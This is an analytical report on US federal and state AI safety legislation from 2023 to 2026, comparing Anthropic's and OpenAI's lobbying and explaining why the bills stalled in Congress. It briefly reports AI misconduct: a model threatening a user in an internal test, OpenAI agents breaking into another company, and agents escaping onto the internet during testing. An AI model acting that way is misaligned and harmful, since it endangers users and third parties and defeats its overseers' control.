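Anthropic's support for California's SB 1047 was lukewarm but still unusual, since Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI might have had to comply with it, also said that California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

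### SB 53 and New York's bill

SB 53, Wiener's bill of the following year, required less of AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised its "legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. In early September 2025 lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits. On 8 September Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported.

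Anthropic endorsed a bill that no longer contained the audits Amodei had requested in 2023. It did not make audits a condition of its support, though that does not mean it asked for their removal.

The bill also required little change from Anthropic. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that it already published its safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. But the law did restrict Anthropic, which might otherwise have been tempted to quietly drop its commitments when competition got harder. As it prepared to comply, Anthropic argued that developers could no longer do this.

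OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 Lehane wrote to Newsom, without naming the bill, and proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the code, so the proposal would have given it almost no new duties in California. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law could be harmonised with federal rules.

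Anthropic did not reliably support state bills either. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier model safety, in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company still had concerns. He thought some of the main definitions were too broad or unclear, and he did not know whether a company would get the chance to fix a deficient safety plan. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 contained no such objections to details. Clark's objections disappointed safety advocates who had expected Anthropic to support the RAISE Act.

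### Federal positions in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI plan by proposing a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Its submission did not ask for the licensing agency that Altman had supported two years earlier. Under the proposal, companies would share knowledge and access to their models, and in return would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

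Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). Goldman noted that his testimony lacked the references to AI safety that had filled his 2023 appearance. Cruz asked what would happen if the United States copied Europe with a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz's question was leading, but a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not defend the licensing he had once endorsed.

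Anthropic took the opposite side on state laws. When Republicans in Congress proposed freezing state AI regulation for ten years, Amodei argued against the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025 and urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. To show why oversight was needed, he described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened a user.

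Anthropic's opposition to the freeze is some of the best evidence in its favour. The freeze would have spared the company from every new state rule for a decade without requiring anything in return, and opposing it meant opposing part of President Trump's main budget bill. Amodei's preferred alternative would have required little new work from Anthropic, since the company already disclosed most of what it wanted the law to require. But a company interested only in lower costs would have welcomed the freeze or kept quiet.

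### Competing requests in 2026

By June 2026 both companies wanted binding federal rules, and each had published a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's framework, found that it covered preemption of state law in much more detail than how to measure a model's capabilities, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing, all of which the system needed to work. If Congress had adopted the framework as it stood, states could have lost their powers well before the federal government was ready to use its own.

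Anthropic published its framework eight days later, alongside Amodei's essay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, companies that broke the rules would face fines tied to their worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

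Meeting either threshold was enough for the framework to apply, so it would also cover a rich laboratory with few customers. The main duties in H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would not apply to such a laboratory.

Amodei and Anthropic said Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only on the safety matters that the federal law covered. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, but four months later its critics were complaining that the rules it wanted were too weak.

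Anthropic and OpenAI also split over a bill in Massachusetts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic praised the state senate's version for raising safety standards. OpenAI objected to the AI provisions in letters to lawmakers and suggested a binding requirement like the one in an Illinois bill. Its earlier letter on SB 1047 had not proposed a binding alternative.

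OpenAI and Anthropic differed again over talks on a bipartisan bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in mid-September OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the negotiations might end with the industry policing itself.

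OpenAI's support would be more convincing if it continued after the bill became demanding, and by late September the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic's doubts suggest that it wanted a tougher law, but it was also circulating its own proposed text.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published that text on 16 October 2026. The 37-page draft was dated 29 September and did not contain the word Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said that it represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

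The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank, but it would require large developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim found that nobody would license them or set standards for their work, so they could certify themselves.

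The power to stop a model was narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it applied only to a foreseeable and imminent danger involving more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

An evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare its own detailed case and take it to a federal court in Washington. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

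The model would therefore stay in use during the government's court case, whereas H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend the model without a court order.

The draft angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called himself "viscerally angry", noted that judges would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

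Hashim's most serious complaint was probably that the draft could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and states would have lost their powers, so only Congress could tighten the rules. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that AI was improving faster and faster.

H.R. 9925 was open to some of the same criticism over preemption, the damage thresholds and letting developers pay their assessors. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than H.R. 9925 on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research, but weaker overall because of the self-certified evaluators and the court order.

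The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June framework. The framework would have let the government block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft required the risk to be imminent. The essay published with the framework listed four grounds for blocking a model, and the draft left out one of them, automated AI research. By the standard Amodei had set in June, a law like this would arguably have been too weak to justify overriding the states.

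### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who led Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced much of the reply alongside objections. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked how the framework would look as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei's ideas on slowing development were so new that the company was still working out whether it could put them in legal language.

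Cimino made a concession on preemption, saying Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court order as a balance, comparing it to the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers, and said the power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. But he accepted that the burden of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

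Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, was not satisfied. He argued that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers that a court can weigh against benefits, but that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue later. He added that a court can restrain a workplace danger without notifying the employer beforehand. An evaluator chosen by the laboratory might also be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the laboratory.

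Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary use of such a power. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration had sent it an export-control directive, after which the company took two of its models offline for everyone. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. This makes the court order understandable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the evaluators unlicensed, since it could have written a licensing requirement that kept politicians out of their decisions.

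Critics outside the safety movement were harsher. Brian Merchant, who writes about the technology industry's effects on workers, rejected the idea that the draft came from real concern and called it "a bad joke" (Merchant 2026, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*).

Amodei conceded more in early December, in a post that 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the document as what looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He promised that the company would support the five elements of his November essay, including waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and said that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed. He strongly disputed the suggestion that Anthropic would not follow through, and wrote that this would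 soon be clear.

A law requiring embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic less than it would have a few months earlier. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had already begun working with such evaluators, so the requirement would mainly affect rivals that had not. Waiting periods, however, could delay Anthropic's own next model.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

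On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a post called "People must remain in control of the future". They wanted frontier labs to agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

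OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capability go further in one respect than the licensing Altman asked for in 2023. He wanted officials to decide whether a powerful model was safe enough, but he did not suggest that some models should not be built for now because they were too capable. As a request to lawmakers, the new proposal is much weaker. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that AI laboratories would agree among themselves, with no regulator to fine a company for breaking them.

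The proposal also depends on measuring how much smarter than people a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But a model can become more dangerous without getting much better at predicting text, for example if its developer gives it better tools or trains it to work on its own for longer.

### The requests of 2023 and the later record

The table sets the two companies' conduct against the three main requests that executives made to Congress in 2023.

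| Request | OpenAI's later conduct | Anthropic's later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (requested by Altman, endorsed by Microsoft's Smith) | Altman called heavy-handed prior approval disastrous in 2025; OpenAI's list of September 2026 left licensing out | Amodei did not request it in 2023; the 2026 draft would require a court order to block a model |
| Testing before release (requested by Altman and Amodei) | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; proposed a voluntary partnership in 2025; asked for mandatory testing standards in 2026 | Sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047, then gave it qualified support; asked for mandatory testing in 2026 |
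| Independent audits (requested by Altman and Amodei) | Opposed SB 1047, which required them; asked for independent assessments in 2026 | Backed SB 53 after lawmakers removed audits; the 2026 draft required evaluators but did not license them |

OpenAI has a worse record than Anthropic. By 2025 it had retreated from all three of its requests, and by September 2026 it had returned to two of them. Anthropic kept testing and audits as goals but accepted or suggested weaker versions when it dealt with specific proposals.

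### Innocent and self-interested explanations

A company can want regulation and still oppose a badly written bill. That fairly describes Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047, since the company named the provisions it disliked and moved towards support when lawmakers changed them. It poorly describes OpenAI's conduct if Wiener was right that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it wanted one national rule. Fifty different sets of requirements would be a real burden, and states are badly placed to handle the national security questions that frontier models raise. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted uniformity, it could have asked for one binding federal law in March 2025. Instead, it asked the government to relieve it of state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Its September 2026 request for mandatory national rules fits that reason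 much better.

Circumstances had also changed in between. In 2025 a new president had rescinded Biden's order on AI, and a plea for licensing would probably have annoyed the White House and achieved nothing else. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company. Either a sincere executive or one who said whatever was popular might have kept quiet in the first year and spoken up in the second. Business Standard carried OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in the same report as Hawley's inquiry into the break-in, when the company had both a reputation to repair and a new reason to worry about its models.

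The simplest explanation based on self-interest is that companies support rules that are far off, cost little or require what they already do, and resist the others. This explains nearly everything OpenAI did. It also explains Anthropic's position on SB 53 and much of the draft bill, but not why Anthropic opposed the freeze on state laws or praised the Massachusetts bill while OpenAI objected to it.

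This record doesn't look much like the plot against smaller rivals that Vance and Cruz described. SB 1047 would have imposed demanding rules while exempting most start-ups, and OpenAI opposed it. The company mostly lobbied for fewer binding duties, as most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared. The record does more to undermine Durbin's hope that companies that asked for regulation would help Congress pass it.

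### What would settle the matter

A company would show that it meant its request by supporting a specific bill with binding rules that could cost it money or delay a release, and by continuing to support it while lawmakers negotiated. SB 53 put hardly anything at risk, whereas a law that might delay a new model by three months would put $1.5 billion at risk if the model earned $500 million a month (an invented figure).

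The bills of late 2026 were better tests of whether the companies backed the rules they had asked for. A firm endorsement of Schiff's MONITOR Act by OpenAI would be strong evidence that it still wanted licensing. The SAFE AI Act, which includes government evaluators and limits on how fast models improve, is the harder test for Anthropic. In December, Amodei promised to support bills that fit his principles, or to seek changes to them, and lawmakers could hold the company to that promise.

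The changes a company proposed would matter as much as its endorsement. An amendment that clarified a definition would be consistent with good faith. One that replaced the commerce secretary's order with a court case, or licensed evaluators with self-certified ones, would do what the October draft did. Lawmakers could learn more by publishing the amendments that companies send them. The public saw Anthropic's draft only because somebody gave it to Politico.

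## How Senate procedure and the dispute over state laws stopped the bills

Few bills become law, whatever their subject. In the Congress of 2021 and 2022, members introduced about 15,000 bills and passed 362 laws, or roughly 2.4%. In the next Congress, they introduced more than 16,000 and passed 274, or about 1.7%. The true rates are somewhat higher because Congress often passes the text of one bill inside another.

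### How much ten failures prove

If ten AI safety bills each had an independent 2% chance of becoming law, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. So Congress would probably have passed none of them even if it had no special objection to AI safety. If its leaders had resolved to block every such bill, all ten would certainly have failed. The failure of all ten should therefore raise the odds that leaders had resolved to block them by a factor of only about 1.2.

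The chances of bills on the same subject are linked. AI safety bills faced the same Senate leaders, often the same committee chair, the same 60-vote requirement and the same argument about state laws. Suppose there was an 80% chance that leaders would block every AI safety bill, and that otherwise each bill had a 10% chance of passing. Each bill would have a 2% chance overall, but all ten would fail about 87% of the time. Passing one bill would also affect the others' chances, since a Congress that had passed one law on testing frontier models would have little reason to pass nine more. We can therefore learn very little from the number of failed bills. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) put the number of AI bills before the two chambers in the dozens, but some were meant to help the industry grow.

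Bills' chances of passing also vary widely around this average. Members introduce many bills mainly to publicise a position. In September 2026, Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Cruz, a committee chair, and Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. A bill with such backing has much better prospects, so this bill's failure is more informative than that of an ordinary bill.

The timing should also have helped. Solender noted that the parties now cooperate mostly after crises, and gave the example of the Congress that passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the Covid pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from Anthropic staff were the closest AI had come to producing a crisis. The points where particular bills stopped are better evidence of why no law followed.

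### Which committee gets the bill

Blumenthal and Hawley developed their 2023 licensing framework in a Judiciary subcommittee they led, so they could hold hearings on it when they wanted. Their later testing bill, S. 2938, went to the Commerce Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) describes that committee as responsible for interstate commerce, science and technology policy, and agencies such as NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in December 2023, chaired the committee.

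Hawley could still publicise S. 2938 outside the Commerce Committee, as Blumenthal did at the hearing on rogue agents, but a Homeland Security subcommittee could not vote on a bill that had been referred to Commerce. Senate leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote, which is presumably why Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to them in September. But Thune, the majority leader, preferred the bill he was writing.

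Committee jurisdiction only partly explains why the bills stalled. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where both of its sponsors sat and which Durbin had once chaired, but it had not advanced by June 2026. Cruz's chairmanship also can't explain the lack of a law in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee. Her committee approved S. 3312, Thune and Klobuchar's self-certification bill, in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

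### The Schumer report

In those two years, Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, had the most control over the Senate's schedule. He decided that senators needed to learn about AI before they wrote laws, and formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In the autumn of 2023, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Senators also attended off-the-record briefings, including a classified one.

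The group published a 31-page report on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's testimony. It recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, Jalonick (2024) reported. The senators did not propose specific legislation. According to The Washington Times (2024), they asked the committees to prioritise subjects such as protecting children online, testing self-driving vehicles and possibly banning AI for "social scoring", in which a government or company rates people by their behaviour.

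After a year of study, the separate committees were again responsible for writing bills, work they could have started in 2023. They had less than eight months left in the congressional term, much of it taken up by an election campaign. Congress neither adopted the spending plan nor passed a law on frontier models in that time.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, blamed the secrecy of Schumer's meetings. They had written to him in June 2023 to object to the meetings being off the record, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they called the closed process "a consequential mistake". Public sessions would have given outsiders a chance to respond to what the companies told senators. But Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings throughout the same period, and those did not produce a law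 either.

The delay probably did more harm than the secrecy. In 2023 Democrats controlled the Senate, the president wanted legislation and the executives were asking for it. But a bill written that summer would still have needed Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and to pass the Republican-controlled House, so it might have failed anyway.

### Why state laws became the price of a deal

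The Senate first voted on preempting state AI laws in 2025, on a proposal that offered no federal safety rules in return. House Republicans had put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, which senators could not filibuster. For the Senate version, Cruz made the freeze a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Blackburn, who wanted to protect musicians and children, agreed with Cruz on a five-year freeze with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate removed the freeze by 99–1, a vote that Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) described as nearly unanimous.

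The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because by the time of the vote the freeze was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The freeze failed because Republicans could not agree among themselves. They had 53 seats and did not need Democratic votes to pass the budget bill.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override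 conflicting state rules.

Congress still had to decide the matter. Cruz told Raw Story that preemption was a priority for the president and added, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress," according to *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

Cruz and most of the industry thought a federal law that left state laws in place would only add to the duties companies already had in California, New York and Illinois. They therefore expected preemption of the state laws in return for accepting federal regulation.

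Most Democrats and safety groups would give up state laws only in exchange for strong federal ones, because a weak federal law that overrode California's SB 53 and similar laws could leave the public with less protection than it had before. ARI and its allies told Senate leaders in September 2026 that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

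Both sides could want a federal law and still fail to agree, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose bills are rated for strictness from 0 to 10, and Republican negotiators would accept a rating of up to 6 if Congress overrode state laws, but no new federal duties if those laws survived. Suppose Democrats would give up the state laws only for a federal law rated 7 or higher. Then no bill would satisfy both sides. Either side could close the gap by conceding one point, but each has a reason to wait for the other to do it.

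Neither side urgently needed a deal, either. Democrats could rely on the state laws while they waited for an election that might strengthen their position, and Republicans could hope that Trump's task force would defeat some of those laws in court. Each new state law also made agreement harder, because it gave companies another reason to want preemption and Democrats another protection to lose.

The distrust also grew because states could lose their powers before the federal rules were ready. Congress could solve this part of the problem by keeping state laws in force until then.

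The dispute also divided each party. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats were ready to compromise while others wanted sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Among Republicans, Blackburn had turned against the freeze in 2025, and Maloy later welcomed the freedom the SAFE AI Act would leave Utah.

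By early December 2026, all three main proposals before Congress left stronger state laws in place. That removed the main objection of the safety groups and many Democrats, but Obernolte was no longer formally involved in Trahan's bill.

Preemption was not the only obstacle. S. 3312 would not have overridden state laws and the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections, yet neither reached a vote of the full Senate. That evidence is ambiguous, because some Republicans may have disliked those bills for leaving the state laws in place. Congress could agree only on a law that required little of anyone. The measures that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June would not force a frontier developer to accept an audit.

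### The Commerce Committee talks

The best test of these explanations came in September 2026, when Thune, the Senate's most powerful Republican, was trying to write a bill with Klobuchar, a Democrat. They and Cruz had been negotiating over catastrophic risks from AI, building on S. 3312. The negotiators published no text. The terms are known mainly from Reuters, which, as Stan reported, relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them.

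The bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company that knew its agents had escaped onto the internet in one test, and then ran a larger test with the same controls, would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable precautions. The duty could therefore cover conduct inside a company, but only if the bill's final wording applied to internal use.

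The bill would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. This power was stronger than the court order in Anthropic's later draft. In return, the bill would have overridden state AI laws.

In principle, this was the bargain both sides had said they wanted: binding federal rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. But the senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans stressed the industry's role. Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the companies to work out how to regulate themselves before Congress turned some of their rules into law, Roll Call reported.

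The bill's scope was also unclear. Cruz wrote on X that the work dealt with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill covering only those threats would have left out the kind of loss of control that had alarmed Congress that summer.

Cantwell, the most important critic, was the senior Democrat on the committee that would have to approve the bill, but she was not part of the negotiations. She raised her concerns publicly on 9 September, and Gold (2026) concluded in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks faced difficulties, although they were still the most likely route to a law that year. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor on 15 September, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Anthropic and several safety groups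 were also sceptical of the talks, while OpenAI supported them.

Cantwell's opposition mattered because of the filibuster. Republicans had a majority on the Commerce Committee and could probably have approved a bill without any Democrats, but on the floor they would have needed at least seven votes from outside their party. Klobuchar could supply one and perhaps persuade others, but many Democrats would look to Cantwell for advice on a bill from her own committee, so a party-line committee vote would have hurt the bill's chances on the floor.

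The talks quickly stalled. Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On 10 September Gold reported that senators might introduce the AI bill as early as the following week. Five days later Thune wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction", and Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch. According to Everett and Gold, Cruz and Klobuchar agreed by 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

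Without a text, nobody outside the negotiations can say which side refused the decisive concession. The known disagreements were about who would test the models and whether the federal standard was strong enough to justify giving up state laws. Both fit the preemption explanation. Time was also short, because the Senate was about to leave for the campaign and three weeks is very little for a law of this kind.

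### The AI Safety Board bill

On the day the standstill became public, Mark Warner tried to bypass the committee. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. The bill was so new that it had no number yet.

The proposal would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would need to have safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

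Under the 45-day rule, a company that handed over a model on 1 March could release it on 15 April at the earliest. If the company needed those weeks for its own tests, the rule would barely delay the release. Access under this rule would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. But the government could have learned of the break-in through the reporting rule, and the board's security controls might have covered internal tests, depending on how the board wrote them.

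Warner told senators that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had talked to thought Congress needed to act. His co-sponsor, Brian Schatz, asked whether the Senate could trust companies to regulate themselves when they were approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history", meaning their first sales of shares to the public. Andy Kim also spoke in favour of the bill.

Cruz's objection was enough to stop the request. He said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He also warned the Senate not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

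Taken by itself, the complaint about haste was fair, because no committee had held a hearing on the bill and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped debate and amendments. Cruz had made a similar point about Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023. But in 2026 Cruz chaired the committee that could have held the hearing, and he had cancelled an AI markup.

Warner offered a short safety bill and wanted to leave other subjects, such as jobs and liability for AI agents, until later. Cruz would not accept federal standards unless Congress also dealt with state laws, so the disagreement that had slowed the Commerce talks also stood in the way of a much simpler bill.

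The objection does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Warner might have found some Republican votes, since Hawley had written in The Washington Post that day that models should go through mandatory national security testing before release. We don't know whether Warner could have reached 60 votes. He had seen the Commerce talks stall, and he probably expected an objection and wanted to put it on the record.

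The shortcut does work for less contentious subjects. Belmore reported that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate and were headed to the House. Kennedy had hoped to use it in mid-September for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Everett and Gold reported that the companies, not the government, would control the switch. His bill therefore avoided Cruz's complaint about giving officials too much power. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a tougher version that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

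The House would have been another barrier, so Warner's bill would probably not have become law before the election even if the Senate had passed it. After a White House meeting with AI executives on the day Cruz objected, Johnson promised that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but he did not commit to a bill. Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session. By 6 December, that session had not produced a law on frontier models.

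### A select committee for 2027

Some Democrats concluded that Congress needed a select committee on AI, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject outside its regular committees. Solender reported in September that Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan one to House Democratic leaders in case they won the majority. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Thune and Schumer to support one in the Senate from the start of the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made the same request on 29 September because he thought Congress needed a dedicated body to keep up with the technology.

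The idea became more practical in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader, and Senate Democrats debated how to put AI guardrails in place quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed both candidates in a letter of 19 November, published by his office (2026). He complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan that the new leader could start on the first day. He wanted outside evaluation of models and clear rules for companies, and suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems from improving themselves autonomously. He also asked the candidates to consider a select committee with enough power and resources to keep pace with AI.

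Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that Van Hollen instead wanted a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members and stronger oversight by existing committees. He also promised to move bipartisan bills through the Senate, including measures to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and establish liability for developers.

Either body's effect would depend on whether it could send bills to the floor. Some select committees can, such as the Senate's committee on intelligence, but many can only investigate and recommend. Hickenlooper wanted his committee to "complement" the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI, which suggests it would mainly investigate. If so, a testing bill like S. 2938 would still go to Commerce. If the new committee could send bills to the floor, it would take power from the chairs of Commerce and Judiciary,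 who might resist. A joint committee could help the two chambers agree on a text early, but the House would also have to agree to create it.

There is also a risk of repeating Schumer's experience, in which senators spent a year learning about AI and ended with recommendations for other committees. Hickok and Rotenberg wanted the next leader to do the work in public this time. They also noted exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That gives Democrats a reason to act, but the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter who chose one of those answers may be angry about electricity bills and have no view on frontier models.

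A new chair of the Commerce Committee might do more to advance a bill than a new committee would. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was in line to replace Cruz if Democrats won the Senate, and she had proposed that developers wait for an independent audit before releasing a dangerous model. But Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have 56 seats at most. They would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump, so they might have to bargain over state laws again.

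Investigations do not need those votes. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have already begun to collect lawmakers' plans for using that power, including on AI companies, in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A committee could use a subpoena to compel testimony from an executive who had declined an invitation, as Altman did in September.

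## The White House, company money and the laws that did pass

Committee chairs and the filibuster help explain where AI bills stopped, but a determined president or angry voters can sometimes push a bill past both. Neither did so before December 2026. Presidents may have made a law look unnecessary by getting promises from the companies, the companies' money may have kept lawmakers from acting, or too few voters may have cared. Congress and three states did pass some AI laws in this period, and comparing them with the failed bills helps test these explanations.

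### Biden's commitments and his order

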